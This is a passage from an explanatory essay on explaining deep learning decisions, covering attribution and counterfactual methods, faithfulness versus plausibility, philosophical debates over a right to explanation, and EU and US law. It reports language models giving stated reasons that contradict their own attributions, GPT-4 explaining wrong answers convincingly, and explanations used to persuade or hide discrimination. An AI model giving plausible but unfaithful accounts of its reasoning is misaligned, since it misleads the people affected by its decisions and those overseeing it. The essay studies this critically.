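# Explaining deep learning to every user: when it is justified, and when explanations mislead or manipulate

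## What an explanation of a deep learning system is, and who receives it

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. A computer sets the numbers used in them, called weights or parameters, by adjusting them until the network's outputs match example data closely enough. Banks use deep networks to evaluate loans, and hospitals use them to help doctors diagnose disease. Engineers choose the network's design and the data, but nobody writes the rule that leads from an input to an output, so there is no written rule to quote when a patient or borrower asks for one.

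Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain the behavior of AI models. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation broadly, as any information that helps a user understand, and pass on to others, why a model behaves as it does. A common demand, which some laws back in part, is that deep learning systems systematically explain their outputs to every user. Judging that demand requires knowing what such an explanation consists of and who gets it.

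### Why nobody can read the output off the weights

Suppose a lender scores loan applications. The simplest scoring rule is a weighted sum, in which each feature of the application (φ) has a fixed coefficient (c):

score = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + cₙφₙ

A formula that uses only a few features people understand is its own explanation. For example, income contributes its coefficient times the applicant's income, which a loan officer can check with a calculator. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) classes short formulas of this kind and small decision trees as intrinsically interpretable.

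Now the lender replaces the formula with a deep network. The input can stay the same. For example, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) uses about 396,000 real loans from the lender LendingClub, with 21 features for each, including the loan amount, interest rate, annual income and ratio of debt to income. The output is an estimated probability of repayment. The network's first layer mixes the features into many new sums and applies a nonlinear function to each, and later layers repeat the process on the results. The network therefore has no separate term for income. An extra £1,000 may raise one applicant's score and do nothing for another's, because its effect depends on everything else in the application.

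The lender has access to all of this and could print every weight. But the printout would often run to millions of numbers, and Mucsányi and colleagues think a person would be unlikely to see any meaning in them. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) also point out in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that the network's design and training procedure interact, and that nobody can predict the net result.

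Single neurons, the small computing units that make up a layer, often do not stand for recognisable things such as "heavily in debt". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, in which a network with more features to represent than neurons packs several features onto the same neurons. A single concept may also be distributed over many neurons in several layers. An astronomy paper, *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), gives the example of "three-armed spiral galaxy". Neurons with mixed roles do not by themselves prove superposition, and designers can limit superposition by constraining the network.

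Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct a network's computations by studying its internal components. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this takes a lot of manual work by specialists and has found little application outside research. The field also lacks accepted measures for distinguishing a true account of the computation from one the researcher has imposed on it. Lenders therefore cannot rely on it to give applicants timely explanations.

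### What people get instead

The usual substitute is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the fact.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For one applicant, the list might begin with −0.12 for the debt-to-income ratio and +0.03 for income. AlMarri and colleagues used a version of SHAP, a widely used attribution method. Roughly, the program starts from a stand-in application with typical values, swaps in the real applicant's values one feature at a time in random order, and records how much the score changes at each swap. Since the changes depend on the order, the program repeats this with other orders and stand-ins and averages the results. The averages add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the typical score. With four orders, five stand-ins and 21 features, explaining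 one applicant's score takes about 4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440 runs of the model.

An attribution describes the model, but readers can easily mistake it for a description of borrowers. AlMarri and colleagues found that, on the same loan data, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM, a conventional model that combines many decision trees, but lowered it in all three language models they tested.

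On images, attribution is shown as a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions with the largest numbers. Ras, Xie and colleagues describe a network that labels a photograph "bedroom", where high values on the pixels of the bed suggest that the label is sensitive to the bed. A basic method multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel by the pixel's value, so a pure black pixel, with value zero, scores zero whatever its role. For the lender's table of 21 entries, a heat map is just a table with coloured cells, though it would be more useful if the network also processed a scanned payslip. In either case, the colours show where the influence lies but not why, and practitioners can interpret the same map differently.

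A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input, with everything else held constant, would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted him at £45,000. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest such change, but Wachter and colleagues allow that several different changes may help more, since the applicant may be unable to make the smallest one. In a credit demonstration in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), a neural network refuses an applicant, who then learns that the average age of his accounts would have to rise from 73 to 80 months. He can achieve this by opening no new account and waiting seven months, but two other factors also have to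 improve, and the bank may have changed its model by then.

An explanation can also consist of similar past cases. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan officer who checks a recommendation to approve "Alice" by looking at earlier applicants who resembled her and also got their loans. In IBM's demonstration of the same toolkit, presented in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), the officer also sees whether those customers repaid. A refused applicant gains much less from the comparison. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) points out that a resemblance to "Person B" may help an engineer but offers the applicant little or nothing.

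Language models also give stated reasons, which are the reasons the model puts into words, including any reasoning text it writes before its answer (its chain of thought). AlMarri and colleagues gave three small open models from 2024 the loan features as text and asked for a probability and a brief explanation. In a separate prompt, they asked whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. All three models answered that the debt-to-income ratio counts against the applicant. But for one of them, Gemma-2-9B, the attributions showed that at high ratios, more debt raised the predicted chance of repayment. This is weak evidence about any single refusal, because the prompt asked about the feature in general and the attributions are estimates from a sample of 250 loans. But it shows that a stated reason can contradict the attribution scores even when a banker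 would accept it.

### Three things "explain" can mean

People who ask a lender to explain its system may want different things. Some want to know how the system works in general. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists this among users' standard questions, under the heading "how". A lender can answer by describing the data and the features, or by providing a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs using rules a person can follow. Arya and colleagues suggest a surrogate for the bank executive, who cares less about Alice than about whether the recommendations are reasonable overall.

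The applicant more often asks why the network gave this output, and the forms of explanation above mostly address that question. Mucsányi and colleagues note that answering it does not provide an understanding of the system.

Whether a decision is justified is a separate question from how the network reached it. Mucsányi and colleagues define a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how a person or system reached it. Ras and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that a person can understand how a network reached an outcome without accepting the outcome as valid. Suppose the network marks applicants down for their home address, a feature that AlMarri and colleagues removed from their data partly because of geographic bias. An attribution could show this correctly without making the refusal any fairer. Conversely, a refusal may be right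 because the applicant could not have afforded the loan, even if nobody can explain the score.

The score is also only part of the decision. If the network outputs 0.71 and the lender refuses everyone below 0.75, an attribution can explain the score but not the threshold. The lender's management chose the threshold, and only management can justify it.

### Who receives explanations

Ras and colleagues distinguish six groups, two of experts and four of lay users. They use a self-driving car as their example. The table applies their division to the loan example and reduces it to four groups.

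| Group in Ras and colleagues | In the loan example | What they want to know | Reduced to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Researcher who designs the network | How settings affect performance, and where errors arise | Developer |
| Developer | Programmer who builds the network into the lender's software | Whether it behaves as intended in each use | Developer |
| Owner | The lender | What the system can do, and whether a fault lies in the network | Auditor or decision-maker |
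| End user | Loan officer | Why the system gave this prediction, and why it falls short of what the seller advertised | Decision-maker |
| Data subject | Applicant | Whether the outcome is ethically acceptable | Decision subject |
| Stakeholder | Regulator, consumer group | Whether development and use respect law and ethics | Auditor |

The developer builds or changes the system, the auditor checks it, and the decision-maker uses its output to make a decision about a person, the decision subject. The system's owner can belong to two of these groups. A lender, for example, acts as an auditor when it tests its own system and as a decision-maker when it sets the cut-off. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports a similar list, with business owners as a fifth group.

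This reduction loses some distinctions. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish the applicant from the past borrowers whose records trained the model. Those borrowers may never learn that their data was used this way, and they may object to it. Tomsett and colleagues also note that one person can hold two roles. A patient is the subject of a treatment decision and usually makes the final decision too, so they list both the patient and the medical professionals as decision-makers, but call this debatable.

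The groups can want conflicting things. An applicant wants to know what would lower his risk score, while the lender may fear that applicants who know will game the system. Regulators and applicants also need different documents. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a conflict between the rigorous documentation needed to prove compliance and the simplicity that end users look for.

### "Systematically" and "to every user"

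In the demand for explanation, "systematically" means with every output, whether or not anyone asks, and "to every user" means to all four groups. In everyday speech only the loan officer is a user of the system, but the demand would lose much of its point if it left out the applicant.

One can accept the first part and reject the second. A lender could compute an attribution for every application and file it for the auditor, while giving the applicant only the decision. Wachter and colleagues also accept the first part, but they want the person affected to receive a counterfactual for every automated decision, including approvals. They do not make this depend on the general public understanding how the algorithm works.

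One could also keep "every user" and give up "systematically". The lender would then owe an explanation to anyone in the four groups, but only on request, or only after a refusal. Mucsányi and colleagues come close to this position. They think explanations are generally unnecessary where bad results have no significant consequences or where the system has earned trust through long use, but that almost any system has somebody who needs one. For example, an engineer debugging a mail-sorting machine needs to know how it recognises postcodes, even though few people who post letters care.

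Objections to the demand therefore often apply to only half of it. The 440 model runs per applicant are a reason against explaining every output, whoever the recipient is. The fear that applicants will game the system is a reason against giving them explanations, but it doesn't weaken an auditor's claim to one.

### Faithful, plausible, and worse

An explanation is faithful when it matches how the model reached its output, and plausible when it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two apart. An attribution that ranks the debt-to-income ratio first is faithful on this point if the score did depend most on that ratio. A letter that cites "high debt" is plausible if it convinces the applicant, but the network may have produced the score from something else.

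Researchers can measure plausibility, which depends on the recipient, by asking people. They cannot measure faithfulness this way because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone able to judge it by eye would already understand the model and need no explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validity of these tests as an open problem, since their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no.

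They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Language models may be especially prone to producing such explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training on human feedback could work against faithfulness. Whoever supplies an explanation can also be tempted to use it to justify and persuade, as people do when they explain themselves. For that reason, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

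Three more terms describe what can go wrong between the provider of an explanation and its recipient.

- A permissive explanation makes a decision seem acceptable without giving good evidence that it is. Example: "Our model assessed 21 factors in your financial profile", which is true and gives the refused applicant no ground for thinking the refusal correct.
- A misleading explanation leads its recipient to a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it. Example: an applicant reads the £45,000 counterfactual as a promise, raises his income, and meets a new model with a different threshold.
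- A fraudulent explanation is one that its provider knows to be false or has selected in order to deceive. Example: a lender knows that its network penalises an ethnic minority through their addresses, tries several attribution methods, and sends out the one that puts income on top.

Using a fraudulent explanation to hide discrimination, as in the lender's case, is called fairwashing. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that an unfaithful but plausible explanation may deceive users about how a model behaves. Poor design alone can cause this. The applicant with the letter cannot tell bad design from fraud, because the difference depends on what the lender knew.

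## Deciding whether an explanation is owed

An explanation can be useful without anyone owing it. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives the example of an accurate weather-forecasting network. Meteorologists might like to know how it reaches its forecasts, since that could teach them something about the weather, but using the forecasts without an explanation wrongs nobody. But if a lender owes refused applicants an explanation, they can justly complain when none arrives, even if explaining would have cost the lender money or made its decisions less accurate. Some statutes create such duties, but a statute can be mistaken, so it matters whether moral reasons also support the duty.

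### Self-advocacy, trust and respect

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends a duty towards decision subjects. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. The city used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss, and the dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh thinks such teachers lack informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. People use it before a decision, when they try to influence the rules or plan how to meet them, and afterwards, when they try to get a mistake corrected. Her argument runs as follows:

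1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they cannot avoid an institution with power over their life prospects.
2. Opaque algorithms, like opaque bureaucracies, threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. People subject to such institutions therefore have a right to explanations.

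Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show that evidence of unfairness alone is not enough. Behm, a man with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the employers gave him a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer to help them and would not know what to do with the score. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant. Vredenburgh calls this a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. People planning ahead instead need causal information, such as what borrowers generally do that leads them to repay.

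Neither kind of explanation requires a lender to trace each score through its network. Vredenburgh would let the lender keep a complex model and describe it with simpler rules, provided that applicants can get free help from experts who know the institution. Caseworkers once gave welfare claimants in Indiana this help. When the state tried an automated system, claimants received denial notices for "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which document was missing.

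But a rule simple enough for applicants to follow may misdescribe a complicated network and give them only an illusion of understanding. Vredenburgh raises this problem herself, and her answer depends on the stakes. She holds that people have no right to an explanation when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high, an institution that distributes harms or entitlements must give up any procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. If the institution distributes benefits instead, she accepts more abstract explanations, because fair competition requires only that the competitors be equally well placed.

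In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases there is no right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, because such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to ground a right. This is a serious objection to Vredenburgh, who accepts that discrimination is hard to detect in a single case and that investigators look for it in statistics about many decisions. But a wrong income figure in one applicant's file leaves no statistical pattern, and the applicant may be the only person able to spot it. How rare such errors are is an empirical question.

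Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from consent. A customer who agrees to a company's use of her data cannot know everything the company will later do with it. They mention a high-school student who received coupons for baby clothes from the retailer Target, which had worked out from her online activity that she was pregnant. Their argument has two premises:

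1. When companies use data in unpredictable ways, a customer's informed consent is incomplete without an assurance of trust.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself after a decision helps to give that assurance in a way that nothing else does.

Kim and Routledge conclude that a right to an explanation after the decision helps complete the consent. Such an explanation can help someone the company has harmed seek redress, or help a customer decide whether to opt out. They apply this to Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple Card in 2019. Her husband received a credit limit twenty times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge think she should have learned how the system produced the difference, including which features it used. In a Carnegie Mellon University press release, Routledge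 described the right as an ethical obligation, independent of any effect on profits.

Explanations may not be the only way to give people this assurance. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) points out that people cross bridges because they trust engineers, and few ask how the bridge stays up. Independent audits might create similar trust in credit models. But an audit of the whole system would not tell Hansson why her own limit was low, so the argument for explanations is stronger when they help people seek redress than when they only build trust.

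An older argument appeals to respect for persons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues take it from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". According to the argument, people are autonomous and can assess reasons for themselves, and an authority that imposes a decision without reasons fails to treat them that way. The authority therefore owes them reasons even when they cannot change the outcome. Supreme courts, for example, publish opinions although the losing side has no further appeal, and the loser can at least criticise the opinion in public.

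Wasserman Rozen and colleagues ask whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's agency. A defender can reply that the lender, not the network, refuses the loan, and that the lender's staff are capable of respect. But then the staff have to give their own reasons, such as why they rely on the score and why they set the threshold where they did. Giving applicants a list of attributions that a program generated and nobody at the lender has read seems to show them little respect.

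According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public as a whole must be able to know how those who govern it use their power, and to challenge that use if necessary. He also argues that opaque systems may make this impossible. A published account of the whole system could meet much of this requirement without a separate explanation for each person. Karlan and Kugelberg reject a right to system-level explanations too, for the reasons already given.

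### Why a universal duty may be a mistake

Robbins objects to the principle that AI must be explicable, which Microsoft, Google and many others have adopted in some form. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but he does not mind when she suddenly starts to dance and cannot say why. Nobody would infer that children must be able to explain everything they do. Robbins concludes that a particular decision needs an explanation because of the harm it can do, not because of who or what made it.

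A general principle would therefore rule out useful systems for no good reason. Robbins mentions networks that flag suspicious card payments, where the customer can just confirm the purchase. He also describes a program that monitors emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins holds that it cannot cause harm, since any cardiac arrest it misses would have gone unnoticed without it. But he admits in a footnote that operators may come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. The program could then cause harm, so it is harder to separate harmless uses from harmful ones than the example of the dancing child suggests.

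For harmful decisions, Robbins thinks the purpose of an explanation is to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output. It should therefore go to the loan officer or the physician. He allows that applicants may need explanations for other purposes, such as contesting an error. But he also thinks that machine learning faces a catch here:

1. An explanation gives a person control over a decision only if she can tell whether the considerations behind it are acceptable.
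2. She can tell this only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows this can write the considerations into a conventional program.
4. Machine learning is therefore unnecessary wherever a decision requires an explanation.

The third step is weak because recognising a bad reason is easier than listing all the good ones and weighing them. A loan officer can reject an applicant's height as a reason, and can agree that debt matters, without knowing how heavily a given ratio of debt to income should count. A network might supply the weights, and the explanation would let her spot the bad reasons. Robbins's argument is stronger where nobody knows what an acceptable reason would look like. His example is a program that paints modern art and explains each brushstroke. Nobody could use those explanations to overrule a stroke. The catch also does not affect a counterfactual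 that tells an applicant what to change, because he can use it without judging whether the lender's criteria are good.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, another philosopher, notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, relying on evidence that it worked. He argues that careful testing of a diagnostic network's accuracy should likewise be enough to justify using it, and that demanding explanations could deprive patients of the more accurate tool.

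London's comparison shows that doctors need not explain how a treatment works, but they still owe patients reasons for it. Informed consent law requires a physician to give the patient an explanation before a procedure, and "this drug relieves pain in most patients, with these risks" can be a good one even if nobody knows the chemistry. The comparison also fits lending badly, because doctor and patient both want a correct diagnosis, while lender and applicant are adversaries, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues observe. A model that is accurate enough for the lender to profit may still be wrong about the applicant.

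In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and co-authors argue that people have limited insight into how they reach their own decisions, and suspect a double standard in some proposals for explainable AI, which demand more than anyone could get from a human official. They think an algorithm's decisions should come with the everyday reasons people give each other, not an account of its inner workings. The law doesn't require even everyday reasons from every human decision-maker. Juries give none, and the legal system relies on their deliberations to restrain bad judgement. Karlan and Kugelberg also argue that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy.

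Vredenburgh mostly avoids the charge, because her right to explanation also covers human bureaucracies. But she also thinks that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, and perhaps stricter, because explaining an algorithm takes little effort. That is true only if easily produced post-hoc explanations are accurate enough to be worth having. Her remarks on credit scoring suggest a better reason. She argues that if the government made banks use several scoring models, a personalised explanation of any one of them would matter less. By the same logic, an explanation matters more when every bank uses the same model than when human loan officers decide, because loan officers differ and a refused applicant can try another.

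### Four functions of giving reasons in law

Judges and officials have long had to give reasons for their decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four functions these reasons serve in law and ask whether explanations to end users can serve them too.

Having to give reasons can improve a decision. A judge who has to write an opinion works more slowly and carefully, and avoids conclusions she could not defend. Explaining a network's score doesn't improve it in this way, because the network gives the same score whether or not an attribution program runs afterwards. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that a duty to explain might influence the people who design and deploy the network, but they expect the effect to be small, which may be too pessimistic. A lender that has to tell applicants which features counted has a motive to remove embarrassing ones before the network scores anyone.

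Reasons also support due process, which requires an authority to give people notice and a hearing before it infringes their core rights. Someone who knows the reasons can write a better appeal, or see that an appeal would fail. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think explanations to end users cannot yet help people decide whether or how to appeal. Post-hoc methods produce clues that an expert has to investigate further, and most people cannot read a chart of feature attributions. A provider that wants its decision to stand also has a motive to be vague.

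Vredenburgh describes a case in which an explanation did help ordinary people. The Australian government detected welfare overpayments with an algorithm that divided a person's yearly income equally across fortnights, so seasonal workers received debt notices for periods in which they had earned little or nothing. Once public campaigns had publicized how the algorithm worked, people could correct the mistakes without an individual explanation. But this was possible because the algorithm was simple arithmetic. A deep network has no comparable rule to publish, so the case is better evidence for using simple rules than for explaining complicated networks.

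The third function is to acknowledge human agency. This function disappears for the decision-maker when a machine takes over, because a network, unlike a person who gives reasons, does not act as a rational agent. For the decision subject, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues only raise the doubt about machines and respect described above and leave the question to moral philosophy.

The fourth function is to strengthen the decision-maker's authority, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think explanations to end users do this very well. People accept decisions more readily when they are given reasons. In a court this is mostly harmless because the reasons also constrain the judge. Colleagues and higher courts read them, and they guide her later cases. When a program writes the explanation, people may accept the decision just as readily, but most of the constraints on the decision-maker are gone.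 Wasserman Rozen and colleagues therefore call this success dangerous. They cite an experiment in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with a placebic justification, one that looks like a reason but contains no information. They also cite a report that GPT-4, a 2023 language model, gave coherent explanations even for wrong answers, and a 2017 survey of hundreds of papers in which research on explanations for transparency had levelled off while research on trust and persuasion had grown sharply.

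Withholding explanations would not necessarily make decision subjects safer. People also tend to trust machines that explain nothing, so withholding an explanation may leave the machine's authority intact and remove a chance to find errors. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that they offer no alternative. Their evidence supports requiring someone to check explanations before people rely on them, especially since explanations can increase overreliance.

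### What lay people want explanations for

The arguments for a duty to explain rest partly on claims about what matters to people. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five three-hour workshops held in late 2019 with 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of its eleven authors worked for Google and four for the market research company Ipsos.

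The participants heard an introduction to machine learning and then discussed hypothetical systems for stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring and police facial recognition. In most scenarios they chose between a system with 75% accuracy and full explanations, one with 85% accuracy and partial explanations, and one with 95% accuracy and no explanations. For the police system, the researchers replaced explanations with rights of appeal and outside oversight.

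Participants wanted explanations mainly to find errors and appeal, or to learn what to change before trying again. Some also mentioned exposing discrimination, and a few hoped that doctors could learn from a network's reasons. Others saw an explanation as a sign of respect, or simply liked to know. A German participant worried that if every employer used the same AI system, someone it rejected once would be rejected everywhere. Vredenburgh's remarks on credit scoring imply the same reason for strictness.

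Participants also named situations where they would not need an explanation. For example, drivers caught on camera running a red light already know why they were fined. Some said they would not understand the explanation anyway, or would be content to know that the system had proved accurate. For stroke diagnosis, participants often preferred accuracy to an explanation, and a Finn remarked that a good explanation is little consolation "if you're already in a casket". Others did not see why they should ask a machine for an explanation they would not ask of a person.

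What people wanted depended on more than how high the stakes were. A stroke and a false arrest are both serious, but several participants who discussed facial recognition cared more about being able to prove their innocence than about the system's accuracy. People's preferences also depended on whether they would get a second chance and whether they could act on the information. For job screening, one British participant expected the company to want accuracy and the applicant to want an explanation.

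Some people hoped for a person who would make an exception, for instance after an accident had left a family with huge medical bills. Woodruff and colleagues call this negotiability, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of a rigid rule does not provide it.

The workshops show what kinds of reasons people have, but not how common those reasons are. The researchers did not report the votes, and they exaggerated some of the trade-offs between accuracy and explanation to stimulate discussion. What people want also does not determine what others owe them. Still, the participants' reasons resemble the interests that Vredenburgh and Mashaw describe, in self-advocacy and respect respectively, which suggests that philosophers did not invent these interests.

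### A letter, a tumour and a loan

The engineer of the mail-sorting machine that Mucsányi and colleagues mention may need to know how it reads postcodes, but the sender of a letter has no claim to know. Vredenburgh would consider the stakes too low, and Robbins would see no harm. Kim and Routledge's worry about unpredictable uses does not arise either, because the sender wrote the postcode for this purpose. But if the machine misreads a postcode and a court summons arrives after the hearing, the stakes are high. The postal service then owes the recipient an account of what happened to the letter, though a heat map of the misread digit would add nothing to that account.

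Robbins discusses a network that checks photographs of moles for cancer. He thinks its outputs need no explanation, because dermatologists also find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like, the network outperforms them, and a positive result leads only to a biopsy. He says little about false negatives, where a patient goes home with an undetected cancer. Even so, a heat map explaining the output may not help her. She needs to know how reliable the network is for people like her. Robbins reports that it performs poorly on dark skin, and researchers can discover this by testing the network on patients with dark skin, without explaining any single output. This supports London's view that testing matters more than explanation.

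A brain tumour leads to harder choices, and Robbins wants the physician to be able to evaluate the network's reasons. A heat map of the scan might help the physician but would probably be useless to the patient. The patient has no rule to comply with and usually no decision to contest, so Vredenburgh's argument gives her only a weak claim to an explanation. But she has to decide whether to consent to surgery, so the physician owes her the reasons for recommending it and an estimate of how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong.

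Most of the arguments apply to a refused loan. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, for which every adverse decision requires an explanation. Kim and Routledge would tell the applicant both how the system works in general and which specific features counted against him. Zerilli and co-authors would oppose requiring an account of the network's inner workings, but they defend giving everyday reasons, roughly the kind an applicant would expect from a human loan officer. Robbins goes furthest, arguing that refusing a loan requires an explanation and that lenders should therefore not use opaque machine learning for it at all. Only Karlan and Kugelberg clearly oppose a right to explanation here, and even they would accept that an explanation sometimes reveals an error that would otherwise be missed.

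The applicant also needs more than a list of features. Robbins points out that someone who learns that his debt-to-income ratio counted against him cannot tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. The lender would have to tell him the threshold and why it chose it, or give him access to someone who can judge whether the ratio justified a refusal.

### The conditions

None of these positions supports explaining every output to every user. Together they suggest that a decision-maker owes an explanation to the person the decision is about when the five conditions in the table hold, although hardly anyone accepts all five.

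| Condition | Who accepts it | Who rejects or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision can do serious harm or change the person's prospects | Vredenburgh, Robbins | Kim and Routledge, who extend their argument to targeted advertising |
| The person cannot reasonably avoid the decision-maker | Vredenburgh | Robbins, for whom harm is enough; Kim and Routledge, who include customers of ordinary companies |
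| The person can use the explanation, for example to appeal, improve or opt out | Vredenburgh, Kim and Routledge | Mashaw, who thinks that people deserve reasons even without an appeal |
| The explanation is true, and the person or a helper can understand it | Vredenburgh; Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, who doubt that current methods achieve this | None of the positions above |
| No other measure would protect the person as well | Vredenburgh; Karlan and Kugelberg, who think this is rarely so | Mashaw, for whom giving reasons is itself a form of respect |

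The most contested condition is that the explanation be useful, because it determines whether a lender owes one to an applicant who cannot appeal and has no prospect of improving his score. On Vredenburgh's view, an explanation cannot overturn the decision without an appeals process, so it would be better to create one, but on Mashaw's view the lender owes the applicant its reasons in the meantime.

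## What the law requires, and what it lets providers withhold

The law already gives some people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but none of the laws in the table entitles every user to an explanation of every output. The right usually belongs to the person the decision is about, and the decision usually has to be a serious one.

| Law | Who can claim | Decisions covered | Status in October 2026 |
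|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | The person whose data the system processed | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | In force |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Harmful decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III | Applies since 2 August 2026, but may have no practical effect yet |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A user whose content or account a hosting service restricts | Removals, demotions, suspensions and similar measures | In force |
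| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | An applicant for credit | Refusals and other adverse actions | In force |
| Minnesota: Consumer Data Privacy Act | A resident whom a company has profiled | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | In force since 31 July 2025 |

### The GDPR and solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

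Articles 13 to 15 require the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, to inform people about these decisions. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. In all three cases, the controller must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) interprets Article 13 as requiring a general account of the system in advance, and Articles 15 and 22 as probably requiring an explanation of the particular decision afterwards.

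For years scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. The GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own. As Chung and colleagues recount, some concluded that the right existed, while others found only a right to be informed about how the system works.

The applicant's right to an explanation also depends on how much a human contributed to the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign every refusal. Under the court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But if the officer treats the score as one consideration among several, the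 applicant probably has no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended the dispute over the right to explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the information she received even showed that her credit was very good.

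An Austrian federal court had ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK sued, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her. The expert wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check what the company told her. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much.

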